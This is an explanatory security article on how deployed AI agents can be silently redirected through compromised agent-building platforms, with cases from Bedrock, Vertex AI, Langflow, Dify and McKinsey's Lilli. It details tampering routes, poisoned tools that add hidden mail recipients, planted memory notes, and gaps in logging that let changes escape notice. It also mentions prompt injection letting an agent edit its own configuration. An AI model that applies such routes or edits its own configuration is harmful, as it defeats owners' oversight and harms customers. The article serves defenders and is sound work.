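# Compromised agent-building platforms and the silent redirection of deployed AI agents

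## What an agent-building platform controls

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step. When a user asks for something, the model picks an action, such as looking up an order. The program carries it out and passes the result back, and the model picks again until it has an answer. Unlike a chatbot, which only writes replies, an agent can also send an email, change a record or pay out money.

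Organisations often build agents on an agent-building platform, which is software for assembling, configuring and running them. Some platforms are workflow builders, where the user draws the steps as connected boxes. Others are automation platforms that link business applications, notebooks that mix text with runnable code, or managed cloud services run by a provider such as Amazon or Anthropic. The platform holds the agent's instructions and often its credentials for other systems, so anyone who controls the platform, including an intruder, can change what the agent does while it keeps serving users in the same chat window. Redirection is any such unauthorised change that makes a deployed agent pursue something other than what its owner approved.

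### The parts of an agent

Take an invented example. A shop runs a support agent that decides 400 refund requests a day and may approve up to $200 on each. It has one system prompt, four tools, one policy document and a memory store. With the settings that surround them, its parts are these:

- The system prompt is the standing text that the model receives before any user's message. The shop's prompt covers what the agent is for and what it must check before it pays.
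- The model is the language model that reads the prompt and picks the steps. The owner usually chooses it by name from a list.
- Tools are functions or outside services that the agent can call. The refund agent can look up an order, look up a customer's record, pay a refund and send an email.
- Flow logic is the fixed sequence around the model. In the shop, any complaint that mentions an injury goes straight to a member of staff.
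- Guardrails are checks that block or hold back certain inputs, outputs or actions. The $200 ceiling is one, and the shop keeps it as a setting on the refund tool.
- Knowledge sources are documents or databases that the agent consults, here the refund policy with its 30-day return window.
- Agent memory is information that the agent stores and reads again in later sessions, such as a note that a customer's last parcel went missing.
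- Credentials are the keys and passwords with which the tools log in to the order system, the payment service and the mail server.

Everything here except the memory belongs to the agent configuration, the stored settings that determine what the agent does. The agent writes its own memory as it works.

On some services, an agent is little more than its configuration. Anthropic's *Define your agent*, part of the manual for its managed service, defines an agent as "a reusable, versioned configuration" that bundles the model, system prompt, tools and skills (packaged instructions for particular kinds of work). Google's *Building Managed Agents* similarly describes a developer saving the configuration once and then calling the agent by an identifier.

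A single field can greatly affect what an agent can do. Anthropic supplies a ready-made set of tools that lets an agent write code, read files and search the web, and every call to these tools is allowed unless the owner sets a different permission policy.

The prompt, for its part, may be several texts. On Bedrock, the AI service of Amazon's cloud division AWS, an agent has its instructions and also four templates: one for checking the user's input, one for choosing actions, one for answering from documents and one for formatting the reply. The owner can edit each template or switch steps off, according to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Agents works*. A reviewer who read only the instructions would miss an edit to any of the four. (AWS has closed this version of the service to new customers, but existing customers can still run agents on it.)

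### From the settings screen to the running agent

The configuration screen is what the owner sees in a browser. The stored configuration behind it is often kept in an ordinary database. The published version is the state of that configuration that the owner has released to real users, and the runtime is the environment where the agent runs. All four normally reflect the same configuration, but they can differ.

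Bedrock illustrates how the runtime uses what the platform has stored. Before launch, the "prepare" step packages the agent's components, including its security settings, and the finished prompts go into a prompt store. When a user sends a message, the runtime fetches the prompts from that store and the earlier conversation from another. It sends them to the model, which predicts which tool to call or which document collection to search. The runtime carries out that step, adds the result to the prompt and sends the prompt back to the model. This repeats until there is a reply or a question for the user.

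The same loop could run a travel-booking agent instead of a refund agent, because everything specific to the shop comes from the data stores that the program reads. The shop or an intruder can therefore change the agent by changing that data, without deploying new software. A company that monitors only its own software releases would not notice the change.

How soon an edit reaches users depends on the platform. In the 1.x versions of n8n, an automation platform, saving an active workflow changed production immediately. Version 2.0, which n8n announced in December 2025, instead saves edits automatically as a draft, typically within 1 to 5 seconds, and they go live only when someone publishes them. n8n's *Save and publish workflows* describes one exception, in which n8n re-publishes the version automatically if a user changes only the workflow's settings.

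In Bedrock, an application calls an agent through an alias, which is a name that points to a version of the agent. The owner edits a working draft, and each version is a snapshot that nobody can alter afterwards. But an authorised user can point the alias to a different version. AWS's *Deploy an agent* presents this as a quick way to undo a bad release. It also means that the agent's instructions can change even though each version is fixed and the application's code stays the same.

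Anthropic's service gives each changed configuration a new version number. A session, meaning one run of the agent, can use either the latest version or a fixed one, according to a software library's documentation on Docs.rs. An application that uses the latest version will pick up an edit the next time it starts a session, while one that uses a fixed version will not. A developer can also override the model, system prompt or tools for a single session. This doesn't change the stored agent, so the override doesn't appear in the version history.

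OpenAI, by contrast, is moving prompts off its platform. It used to encourage developers to store prompts there and call them by an identifier. According to its help pages, their code needed a version number only to pin an older prompt. OpenAI scheduled stored prompts to shut down on November 30, 2026, and now tells developers to move the text into their source code, where prompt changes go through the same review and release process as product changes. OpenAI's *Prompting* advises developers to "treat prompts as application code." This closes one way to redirect an agent silently, because a new prompt then requires a software release. The code repository then needs protection, and the agent's tools and memory may still be hosted on a platform.

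### MITRE's definition and the basic security terms

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. Its entry AML.T0081, "Modify AI Agent Configuration", covers attackers who "modify the configuration files for AI agents on a system" (MITRE ATLAS, 2026). Such a change outlasts any single agent and affects every agent that shares the configuration. MITRE's examples include an edited system prompt, replaced knowledge sources, altered tool settings and a deleted rule requiring human approval for risky actions. Many platforms keep these settings in a database rather than in files, but changing them there has the same effect on the agent.

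An intruder may gain from just reading the configuration. According to a neighbouring MITRE ATLAS entry, developers often leave credentials in configuration files for convenience, even though secure vaults exist. In the shop's case, those credentials could let an intruder access the payment service without going through the agent.

MITRE added AML.T0081 in September 2025, in a batch of agent techniques developed with the security company Zenity. The same release introduced a grade for the evidence behind each technique. In MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), "Feasible" means that a technique has worked in a research or academic setting, "Demonstrated" that it has worked in a red-team exercise (a mock attack by friendly testers) or another demonstration on a realistic system, and "Realized" that a threat actor has used it in a real incident. The July 2026 release grades AML.T0081 as Demonstrated.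 ATLAS has switched to monthly releases (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*), so grades can change quickly.

In a closely related technique, tool poisoning (AML.T0110), an attacker tampers with a tool's description, code or responses so that it does something other than its stated function. MITRE rates this technique Realized, its top grade, and cites a report of a backdoored email tool that stole users' messages. Attackers have subverted agents' tools in practice, though in that case through a malicious software package rather than a captured platform.

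ATLAS describes attack techniques, but a defender also needs to know whether a particular product is vulnerable to them. A CVE number publicly identifies a single software flaw, and a CVSS score rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. The KEV catalog lists the flaws that the US cybersecurity agency CISA knows attackers have exploited. A remote code execution flaw lets an outsider run their own program on someone else's server. On an agent-building platform, that program may be able to rewrite every agent the server holds.

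### How redirection differs from prompt injection

Redirection through the platform changes an agent's instructions, or the tools and documents it trusts. Prompt injection, the better-known attack on agents, leaves that configuration intact and hides instructions in content the agent reads. For example, a customer of the shop might attach a receipt containing instructions that staff cannot see but the model reads and follows.

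Developers can train a model to distrust instructions in incoming content, and they can filter that content before it reaches the model. These defences do little against an attacker who changes the system prompt, because the model is supposed to follow it. The model may still refuse a blatantly criminal instruction, but if the attacker changes a shop's return window from 30 days to 365 in the policy document, the model has no way to detect the change.

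Some attacks work through a tool's code and do not involve the model's judgement. MITRE ATLAS gives the example of an email tool that sends the requested message but secretly adds a blind-copy recipient. The model called the right tool for the right reason, so even perfect resistance to prompt injection would not have prevented the harm.

An injected instruction usually affects only the conversation that contains it, or a thread that several people share, whereas a changed configuration affects everyone the agent serves until somebody restores the original.

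For tools, MITRE distinguishes injection from tool poisoning by where the malicious content originates. The attack is injection if a customer plants instructions in a record that a legitimate order-lookup tool returns, and tool poisoning if the tool itself is malicious or compromised and supplies the instructions.

Memory blurs the distinction between injection and a lasting change to the agent, because ordinary conversation can write to it. An injected instruction can leave a note that the owner never approved and that the agent reads again in later sessions. Defenders would have to both delete the note and block further injected messages.

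### What tampering would look like in the refund agent

In each case below, someone alters only one part of the shop's agent, and the agent keeps answering promptly and politely.

| Part | Harmful change | Visible effect |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | A new sentence tells the agent to skip the proof-of-purchase check | Refunds appear in the accounts with no matching order |
| Order lookup | The tool reports every parcel as late | The agent refunds orders that the courier's records show as on time |
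| Customer-record lookup | The tool also copies each record to an outside address | Replies stay the same, and only network logs show the extra traffic |
| Refund payment | The ceiling rises from $200 to $2,000 | Single payments above $200 appear in the accounts |
| Email | The tool adds a hidden second recipient | Customers get their usual message, but the mail server's log lists an extra address |
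| Policy document | The return window grows from 30 days to 365 | The agent approves months-old purchases and quotes the false rule to customers |
| Memory store | A false note marks one customer as pre-approved | That customer's claims always succeed, and everyone else's go as before |

With the $200 ceiling in place, the agent could pay out at most $80,000 a day, and the shop would presumably notice if the agent approved all 400 requests at the limit. A change that affects only one request in twenty is harder to spot, because the agent gets 20 decisions a day wrong, worth up to $4,000, and handles the other 380 as the owner intended. Copying the customer records would not affect any decision, so a manager who tested the agent by chatting with it would find nothing wrong.

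## Finding who and what can change an agent

A company that wants to protect an agent needs an inventory of every part of the agent's configuration, where each part is stored, and everyone and everything that can write to that place. The settings screen shows most of the parts. Identifying who and what has write access takes longer, because it isn't limited to the people with an edit button. An automated account that installs new releases may also have it, as may the platform's own database login, administrators who can grant themselves any permission, and sometimes the agent itself.

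The shop with the refund agent could start with the text the model receives and trace it back to the record where it is stored. It would list the identities that can edit this record (in a cloud service, an identity is any user, program or role that can hold permissions), and then the people who can log in as those identities or change their permissions. For tools, it would also need to check who can edit the programs behind them, because an agent's configuration often holds only a tool's description and a pointer to a program that runs somewhere else. Anyone who can edit that program can change what the agent does without opening the agent's settings.

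### Eight routes on Amazon Bedrock

The security company XM Cyber published a map of this kind for Amazon's Bedrock in March 2026. XM Cyber researcher Eli Shparaga described eight routes in The Hacker News, each starting from a permission in a customer's AWS account.

| Target | Permission needed | What the holder can do |
|---|---|---|
| Model logs | PutModelInvocationLoggingConfiguration, or the right to delete stored logs | Send the record of every prompt to a different store, or erase past records |
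| Knowledge sources | Read access to the source files, or to stored passwords for services such as SharePoint | Copy documents without going through the model, or log in to the connected service |
| Knowledge index | GetKnowledgeBase, together with the index's credentials | Take control of the indexed copy that the agent searches |
| Agent | UpdateAgent or CreateAgent, with CreateAgentActionGroup for tools | Rewrite the agent's prompt or attach a new tool |
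| Code behind a tool | UpdateFunctionCode or PublishLayer in Lambda, AWS's service for running small programs | Change what happens when the agent calls the tool |
| Flow | UpdateFlow | Add a step that copies data elsewhere, alter a business rule or swap the encryption key |
| Guardrail | UpdateGuardrail or DeleteGuardrail | Weaken or remove the filters |
| Shared prompt | UpdatePrompt | Change a template that many agents and applications use |

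All eight routes need a permission that somebody in the account already holds, and none depends on a flaw in the model. XM Cyber writes that attackers target the "permissions, configurations, and integrations surrounding the model". A customer can't rely on a patch and has to remove the permission from anyone who doesn't need it. XM Cyber says it validated the routes, but it doesn't report any criminal use of them. It sells software for mapping such routes, though anyone can check the permissions against Amazon's documentation.

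The routes in the last five rows matter most to a defender worried about redirection because they change what the agent does. The log and knowledge-source routes mainly allow theft and concealment. The index route could allow theft or redirection, because someone with full control of the index could presumably replace the indexed refund policy as well as read it. That route also begins with GetKnowledgeBase, which AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon Bedrock* classes as a Read permission. A company that searched its account only for Write permissions would miss that permission.

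XM Cyber's eight routes are a good starting point for an inventory but not a complete one, because AWS's list has write permissions that do not appear among them. IngestKnowledgeBaseDocuments adds documents directly to a knowledge base. AssociateAgentCollaborator connects an agent to a second agent, which can then take on part of its work. PutResourcePolicy changes who may use a resource, so someone who holds this permission may be able to give others write access.

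This list of permissions also covers an ageing service, which Amazon now calls Agents Classic. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode* gives July 30, 2026 as the date the service closes to new customers, and directs customers who want similar features to its successor, AgentCore. AgentCore has its own permissions under its own prefix, so a company that runs agents on both services needs to search for both sets of permissions.

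In a 2026 conference talk that covered AgentCore, Parizer and Peleg, researchers at the security company Varonis, advised customers to separate the permissions of "workload & deployment roles". An agent runs under the workload role and is installed using the deployment role. If a company uses one role for both, a successful prompt injection may allow the agent to edit its own configuration.

### Which permissions reach users

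UpdateAgent is less powerful than it looks on the map because it changes only the agent's working draft. Somebody then has to make the draft live with a second call, PrepareAgent, according to *AWS Bedrock Agent or Action Group Manipulation* (2026), a detection rule published by Elastic, which sells search and security-monitoring software. Even then, an intruder would normally also need permission to move the live application's alias to the changed version. AWS's *Deploy a flow to your application using versions and aliases* describes a similar arrangement for flows.

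The exception is the test alias that Bedrock gives every new agent, which AWS says points to the working draft. If the shop's website still called the test alias after launch, an edit to the draft could reach customers without anyone moving an alias. The inventory should therefore record which alias each application calls.

The shop can also let developers edit the draft but allow only the release account to move the live alias. One developer's stolen password is then not enough to put a new system prompt in front of customers.

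A fixed version of the agent records which Lambda function to call but does not contain the function's code. Unless the owner has also tied the agent to a fixed version of the function, someone with the UpdateFunctionCode permission can rewrite the order lookup without changing the agent's version number. The permission belongs to Lambda, so a search for permissions that begin with "bedrock" will not find it.

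Permissions can also cover too many agents. AWS's *Identity-based policy examples for Amazon Bedrock Agents* includes a sample policy that uses a wildcard to allow actions, including PrepareAgent, on every agent in the account. AWS notes that customers can narrow such a policy to particular actions and resources. A company that copied the sample unchanged would let the person who maintains a lunch-menu bot prepare the refund agent too. Elastic recommends limiting agent-editing permissions to a small set of administrative roles.

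### McKinsey's Lilli

An outsider with no permissions may also gain write access through an ordinary software flaw. The consultancy McKinsey had such a flaw in Lilli, the internal AI platform it launched in 2023 for chat, document analysis and searching the firm's research. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, published in March 2026, Lilli was available to more than 43,000 employees and processed over 500,000 prompts a month.

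CodeWall is a security start-up whose only employee was its founder, Paul Price, according to the Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*. On February 28, 2026, an AI agent that CodeWall had built to look for security holes found one in Lilli without having a login. The agent had found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, which are addresses where software can send requests. Twenty-two did not require a login, and one had a SQL injection flaw, meaning that part of an outsider's request could become part of a database command. CodeWall says the agent could read and write to the entire production database within two hours. Price told The Stack that this had cost $20 in model usage.

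Two of CodeWall's findings matter more for redirection than the volume of data that the press concentrated on, which by CodeWall's count included 46.5 million chat messages and 57,000 user accounts. CodeWall's agent found 95 model configurations across 12 types of model, which revealed Lilli's instructions and guardrails. CodeWall also says that Lilli's system prompts were in the same database that the agent could write to. An attacker "could have rewritten those prompts" with one database command, CodeWall wrote, and so changed the advice that consultants received without a new software release.

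CodeWall describes its testing as "verification-only" and does not report changing a prompt. It told the Financial Times that its agent had stopped trying to access files and reported the problems once it found them. A security director quoted by The Stack spoke of "95 writable system prompts", but in its post CodeWall gave 95 as the number of configurations found and did not say how many prompts were writable.

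CodeWall says it emailed McKinsey on March 1. The next day McKinsey's head of information security acknowledged the message, and the company closed the open endpoints, took its development environment offline and blocked public access to the documentation. CodeWall published its account on March 9. Two days later, McKinsey confirmed the vulnerability in its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) and said it had fixed the problem within hours. It also said its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, had found "no evidence" that CodeWall or anyone else without authorisation had accessed clients' data or confidential information.

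That statement is about client data and doesn't mention the prompts. It leaves open whether an outsider could have changed them.

In *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), the security analyst Edward Kiledjian judged the flaw credible but its claimed scope unproven, because CodeWall published no screenshots or file hashes and did not distinguish between the data it could have reached, the data it opened and the data it took. Kiledjian also questioned whether McKinsey's public disclosure policy, which Price treats as authorisation for the test, covered a production database.

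Kiledjian points out that CodeWall gave no evidence of where its access rights ended. This matters for redirection because a database login can have write access to one table and only read access to another. The flaw was in an endpoint that saved employees' search queries, and CodeWall has not shown publicly that the login that endpoint used could also alter the prompts.

Price, however, told The Stack that McKinsey's team had proofread and amended the post before agreeing on a publication date. If so, McKinsey had a chance to object to the claim about write access. Michael D'Angelo, co-founder of the AI-testing company Promptfoo, argues in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that the public record supports the general outline of the incident but doesn't prove every count or step. That seems right. McKinsey confirmed a flaw. The claim that the prompts were writable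 is plausible but rests on CodeWall's word, and there is no report that anyone altered one.

Even on the cautious reading, Lilli shows why an inventory should list software as well as people. If CodeWall is right, a feature for saving searches could change the whole platform's instructions, and asking which employees could edit prompts would not have revealed this. A company can fix this by giving the feature a database login that has no access to the prompts, or by moving the prompts elsewhere.

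### Whether a changed prompt leaves a trace

CodeWall also wrote that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail". Kiledjian calls this too absolute, because whether a change leaves a trail depends on whether the company audits its database and keeps old versions of its configuration. McKinsey has not said publicly what Lilli recorded. Even a good audit log might mislead, since a command that arrives through SQL injection normally runs under the application's own login. The log would attribute the edit to Lilli, and an investigator would have to match that entry to a web request made at the same moment.

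On Bedrock, the claim is false for edits made through the normal interface. AWS's CloudTrail service records activity in a customer's account from the day the customer opens it. AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* says that CloudTrail logs management operations by default, including changes to agents. Each entry shows who made the request, when, and from which IP address.

However, according to the same page, CloudTrail doesn't by default log what AWS calls data events, such as reading or writing a file in S3, its file storage service. If the shop keeps its refund policy in S3, CloudTrail would record an edit to the system prompt, but someone could change the return window from 30 days to 365 without leaving an entry unless the shop had turned on logging for data events. Calls to the agent are data events too, so without that logging the shop might know when the prompt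 changed but be unable to tell from CloudTrail how often customers used the agent afterwards.

A change can be logged without anybody noticing it. Elastic's rule raises an alert when an identity makes one of the listed agent-editing calls for the first time in seven days, so an intruder using the login of a developer who edits agents every week would not trigger it. Elastic has to limit the alerts somehow, because developers change prompts and tools so often that an alert for each change would soon be useless. The rule also covers only calls to Bedrock, so it will not detect new code in a Lambda function.

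XM Cyber's first route targets the logs of prompts and model replies, which are separate from CloudTrail's record of administrative calls. Switching off or redirecting the prompt and reply logs is itself an administrative call, so it appears in CloudTrail, where Elastic's rule *AWS Bedrock Model Invocation Logging Disabled or Modified* looks for it.

XM Cyber claims that traditional application monitoring is much less likely to detect a change to a shared prompt. This claim is weaker than CodeWall's and holds up better. Evidence of the change may well exist, but in a log that the team responsible for the agent doesn't normally read.

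### Access that roles and screens do not show

An administrator who fills in the inventory by logging in as an ordinary user and noting which settings appear can miss changes that user is able to make. Before version 0.6.12 of Dify, an open-source platform for building applications on language models, the web interface hid an app's orchestration page from ordinary users, but the server still let them view and change the orchestration, meaning the way the app's prompt, model and tools fit together. NVD's *CVE-2025-43862 Detail* (2025), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes this as an access-control flaw.

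OSV's *CVE-2025-43862* (2025), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, gives the flaw a CVSS score of 7.6, a high rating. The attacker needs a low-privilege account but no help from another user, and the entry rates the effect on data integrity as high. A second flaw, which Dify fixed in the same version, let ordinary users edit apps' names, descriptions and icons. OSV's *CVE-2025-32795* (2025) scores it at 6.5. Upgrading fixes both. For the inventory, every account on an unpatched Dify server counts as a writer, whatever its role. The only way to be sure who can change an agent on any platform is to test what the server accepts from a low-privilege account.

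Permissions can also grant more power than their names suggest. In *Double Agent*, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) of XM Cyber examined Agent Engine, the part of Google's Vertex AI cloud service that hosts agents. The permission aiplatform.reasoningEngines.update lets its holder update a deployed agent, including the code of its tools. The researchers put their own code into a currency-conversion tool, and it ran on Google's servers when the agent next used the tool. A request from either the attacker or an ordinary customer can trigger the code.

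The new code then had the permissions of the account that Google attaches to such agents by default. (Google calls this account a "service agent", but it is not an AI agent.) Shparaga and Hasson could use it to read every chat session, the agents' memories and files in the project's storage. The memory permissions they list end in a wildcard, which should also allow changing memories. So the right to update one agent gave access to other agents' data. On services where several agents share a runtime, new code in one agent may also be able to reach the others.

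Google replied that the service was "working as intended" but passed the report to its product team. In January 2026 the researchers therefore left the fix to customers, advising them to restrict the update permission tightly. A company can also record, next to each person who can update an agent, everything the agent's own identity can access.

Shparaga and Hasson found a starker mismatch between a role's name and its actual access in a related Vertex AI feature, which runs large computing jobs on a cluster of machines using a software library called Ray. Someone with the read-only role "Vertex AI Viewer" could get full control of the cluster's main machine through a link in Google's console, then read and change data in the same project's storage and databases. If that storage held an agent's policy documents, they could rewrite them.

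### The refund agent's inventory

Suppose the shop runs its refund agent on Bedrock and keeps the $200 ceiling as a setting on the Lambda function that pays refunds. Two administrators can change everything in the account, so the table leaves them out. There are also five developers, three support managers and a release account, which installs approved changes automatically. A contractor who built the email tool last year still has a login that can edit every Lambda function. The program that uploads product photos to the website can write to the S3 folder that holds the refund policy.

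| Part | Store | Who can write to it | Do they need to? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt and model choice | Agent's working draft in Bedrock | Developers, release account | Developers yes, for drafts; release account yes |
| Choice of live version | Alias in Bedrock | Developers, release account | Release account yes; developers no, apart from one on call to undo a bad release |
| List of tools | Agent's working draft in Bedrock | Developers, release account | Developers yes, for drafts; release account yes |
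| Code of the four tools | Lambda | Developers, release account, contractor | Release account yes; developers only in a test copy; contractor no |
| $200 ceiling | Setting on the refund function in Lambda | Developers, release account, contractor | Release account yes, after a manager approves; others no |
| Rule that sends injury complaints to staff | Flow in Bedrock | Developers, release account | Developers yes, for drafts; release account yes |
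| Content filters | Guardrail in Bedrock | Developers, release account | Release account yes; developers no |
| Refund policy | File in S3 | Support managers, developers, photo uploader | One support manager yes; others no |
| Memory | Bedrock's memory store | The agent, and so indirectly any customer who talks to it | Agent yes, but only for notes about the customer in the conversation |
| Passwords for the order system, payment service and mail server | AWS's vault for secrets | Developers, release account | Neither, if the vault changes the passwords automatically |

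Four of the ten rows (the tools' code, the ceiling, the refund policy and the passwords) depend on permissions outside Bedrock. An audit of Bedrock permissions alone would have missed the contractor, who could raise the ceiling to $2,000, and the photo uploader, which an intruder could use to extend the return window to a year.

The shop can end the contractor's access the same day, and the uploader needs only a folder of its own. Changing the developers' access will take longer, because they now put fixes live themselves and the shop can't sensibly end that access until somebody else is available to review and release their changes.

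## Assessing self-hosted agent builders: Langflow and Flowise

A company can also run an agent-building platform on its own server. Langflow and Flowise are two popular open-source workflow builders for this, and both call the diagram of an agent a flow. Amazon patches Bedrock, but a company that hosts its own builder has to install patches itself. If it leaves a remote code execution flaw unpatched, an outsider may be able to get in even if the company controls permissions carefully.

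Whether someone could have taken over a self-hosted Langflow or Flowise server depends largely on which version it ran, whether outsiders could reach it over the internet, whether it required a login, and how long it went unpatched after a flaw became public. The owner can use these facts to tell whether a break-in can be ruled out, but not to prove that one happened.

### Langflow's record

IBM has owned Langflow since early 2025, when it bought the software company DataStax, according to The Stack (2026). Before 2026 there was evidence of attacks on only one Langflow flaw. In *Same Target, Different Playbooks*, Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity (2026) counted 11 more by August. They work for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about exploited flaws and runs decoy Langflow servers to see who attacks them. A thirteenth exploited flaw, CVE-2026-0768, followed at the end of August. The table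 covers six of the 13 and four flaws that IBM disclosed in October 2026.

| Flaw | CVSS | What an attacker needs | Fix | First reported attack | Added to KEV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | 9.8 | No login | 1.3.0 | April 12, 2025 | May 5, 2025 |
| CVE-2025-34291 | 9.4 | A logged-in user who opens a hostile web page | Any version after 1.6.9 | January 23, 2026 | May 21, 2026 |
| CVE-2026-0770 | 9.8 | No login | No confirmed version; run the newest release | February 14, 2026 | July 21, 2026 |
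| CVE-2026-33017 | 9.3 | No login | 1.9.0 | March 18, 2026 | March 25, 2026 |
| CVE-2026-5027 | 8.8 | An account, or nothing if automatic login is on | 1.9.0 | May 20, 2026 | Not by October 30 |
| CVE-2026-0768 | 9.8 | No login | Unconfirmed; stricter checks in 1.11.6 and 1.12.0 | August 29, 2026 | Not by October 30 |
| CVE-2026-93680 | 9.8 | No login | 1.13.0 | None reported | Not by October 30 |
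| CVE-2026-110186 | 9.8 | No login | 1.13.0 | None reported | Not by October 30 |
| CVE-2026-110193 | 8.8 | A low-privilege account | 1.13.0 | None reported | Not by October 30 |
| CVE-2026-110192 | 6.5 | An account | 1.13.0 | None reported | Not by October 30 |

The first six all let an attacker run code on the server. An owner who relied on the KEV catalog would have learned of most of these attacks late or not at all. CrowdSec's *CVE-2025-34291 Exploited in the Wild* (2026) dates the first attacks on that flaw to January 23, and CISA listed it 118 days later. By October 30 the catalog held only six of the 13 Langflow flaws. CISA and VulnCheck may well apply different standards, and an attempt on a decoy doesn't prove that a real company lost anything. But the lower standard seems right for deciding whether to investigate a server.

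Even VulnCheck's dates can lag. It listed CVE-2026-5027 as exploited on June 8, but Reiter and colleagues report that an intruder used the same flaw to get into one of their decoys on May 20.

The October flaws affect every release from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. The worst two let an outsider bypass the login or run code, and the other two let a user with an account run code or read poorly protected credentials. Version 1.13.0 came out on October 22, six days before IBM's bulletin, so owners who upgraded at once had the fix before the flaws were public. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) reports no attacks, but it does report that Metasploit, a public toolkit for testing break-ins, already has a module for CVE-2026-93680. The module lists the tools a server offers but runs no code there. On October 29, IBM also published records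 for 29 other Langflow flaws.

### Version, exposure and login

The owner needs to know which version the server ran on each date, because upgrading doesn't undo an earlier intrusion. Published version ranges aren't always reliable. For CVE-2026-33017, Techzine's *Langflow RCE flaw exploited within hours, CISA warns* (2026) gives 1.8.1 as the last vulnerable version, but heise online's *Patch now! Malicious code attacks on AI tool Langflow observed* reports that Langflow's developers say 1.8.2 is also vulnerable.

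It is less clear which versions CVE-2026-0768 affects. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (2026) lists all versions up to 1.4.2, while GCVE's *CVE-2026-0768* (2026) lists only 1.4.2, which may simply be the version the researchers tested. Langflow released stricter code checks on September 1, 2026, but according to Holm Security's *Cybercriminals are hijacking Langflow servers for cloud keys* (2026), it had not confirmed that they close the flaw. An owner who ran version 1.8 that spring therefore can't safely assume the server was immune. A recent release date doesn't guarantee safety either, since version 1.12.8 came out on the same day as 1.13.0 and still has October's flaws.

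A builder is exposed if anyone on the internet can open its address. The scanning company Censys counted about 7,000 such Langflow servers in June 2026, The Stack reported. VulnCheck's data showed that hundreds were still vulnerable. Jim Sherlock of the security firm ProCircular told The Stack that most companies have no idea how many builders they run, because teams set them up to show a prototype, and that nobody patches them afterwards. An owner who checks only the production server could miss an old demonstration copy that holds the same keys.

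A firewall would block most of the attacks in the table, but it protects less well against CVE-2025-34291. A hostile website can exploit this flaw through the browser of a logged-in employee, and that browser may well be inside the firewall. VPN Central's *CISA adds exploited Langflow origin validation flaw to KEV catalog* (2026) attributes the flaw to loose rules about which other websites may contact Langflow, combined with the way Langflow handled login cookies.

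Until version 1.13, Langflow by default logged every visitor in as a superuser, with full rights, without asking for a password. The setting that does this, LANGFLOW_AUTO_LOGIN, is meant only for development, according to a warning in Langflow's code. CVE-2026-5027 has a severity score of 8.8, just below critical, presumably because an attacker needs an account, but this setting gives every visitor one.

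Requiring a login still leaves some routes open to attackers. CVE-2026-33017 was in a feature that let people without accounts run flows the owner had made public. IBM's *Langflow is affected by multiple authentication bypass, path traversal, authorization* describes another flaw in the part of Langflow that offers flows as tools to other AI applications. Because an earlier fix was incomplete, that part treated callers without a login as the superuser in some set-ups.

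### A worked exposure window

Suppose the shop had built its refund agent on Langflow 1.8.1, on a server open to the internet, and upgraded on the day a finished fix came out. For CVE-2026-33017, the dates are these:

- Langflow's developers published the flaw on March 17, 2026, at 20:05 UTC.
- The first attack on a decoy came on March 18 at 16:04 UTC, just under 20 hours later.
- Version 1.9.0 came out on April 14.

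The first two dates are from *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) by Sysdig, the security company that ran the decoys, and the third is from CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026). The shop would have been exposed for 28 days, from March 17 to April 14, despite upgrading promptly, and attackers were active for all but the first day. They had no public exploit code to copy, so Sysdig concludes that they worked from the advisory. Sysdig puts the median time that organisations take to install a patch at about 20 days. At that pace, the shop would have upgraded on May 4, after 48 days of exposure.

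The shop could have ended its exposure sooner. BeyondMachines' *Critical Langflow RCE Vulnerability CVE-2026-33017 Exploited Within Hours* pointed readers to a development build, 1.9.0.dev8, which already had the fix, and Sysdig advised owners to restrict access to the vulnerable feature in the meantime. CISA's deadline for US federal agencies to address the flaw was April 8, six days before the finished release, so an agency would have needed one of these measures to meet it.

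The shop can use the 28-day window to decide how far back to check. At 400 refund requests a day, that's 11,200 decisions. The shop can't assume the trouble ended with the April 14 upgrade, because upgrading fixes the vulnerability but doesn't remove an intruder who already got in. If it can't rule out a break-in, it should plan on rebuilding the server.

It would then have to repeat the calculation for every other flaw the server had. Version 1.9.0 did not fix CVE-2026-55255, which let one logged-in user run another user's flow. The Operator's Brief gives 1.9.2 as the fix and June 25 as the start of attacks. Version 1.9.0 also did not fix CVE-2026-9198, which lets outsiders run code on any default installation. SecurityWeek's *CISA Warns of Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Tomcat Vulnerabilities* reports that IBM released a fix for that flaw, version 1.10.1, on July 17. By August 6, CSA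 Singapore's *Active exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in IBM Langflow OSS* (2026) was warning of attacks.

CVE-2026-0768 had a far longer window. It became public on January 9, 2026, about six months after researchers had reported it, and Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Langflow* (2026) still listed no patch on February 13. The stricter checks arrived on September 1, 235 days after the disclosure, though the first reported attack came only three days before they did.

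A server can remain exposed after it is patched. CVE-2026-33497, fixed in version 1.7.1, let outsiders read the secret key that Langflow uses to sign login tokens. CrowdSec saw 275 IP addresses try to exploit the flaw in the last two weeks of August 2026 and advised owners to replace the key after upgrading. Until the key is replaced, someone who had copied it could presumably still forge a login on the patched server.

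### Why the same flaw keeps coming back

An agent builder has to run code that its users write. When no built-in component meets their needs, users can write their own, in Python for Langflow or JavaScript for Flowise. The security company depthfirst (2026) describes running code from logged-in users as Langflow's core feature. It adds that ordinary security scanners are of little use on Langflow because they flag every place the program runs code. Code execution in such a product is usually a flaw because the wrong person can trigger it or because the code can reach too much once it runs.

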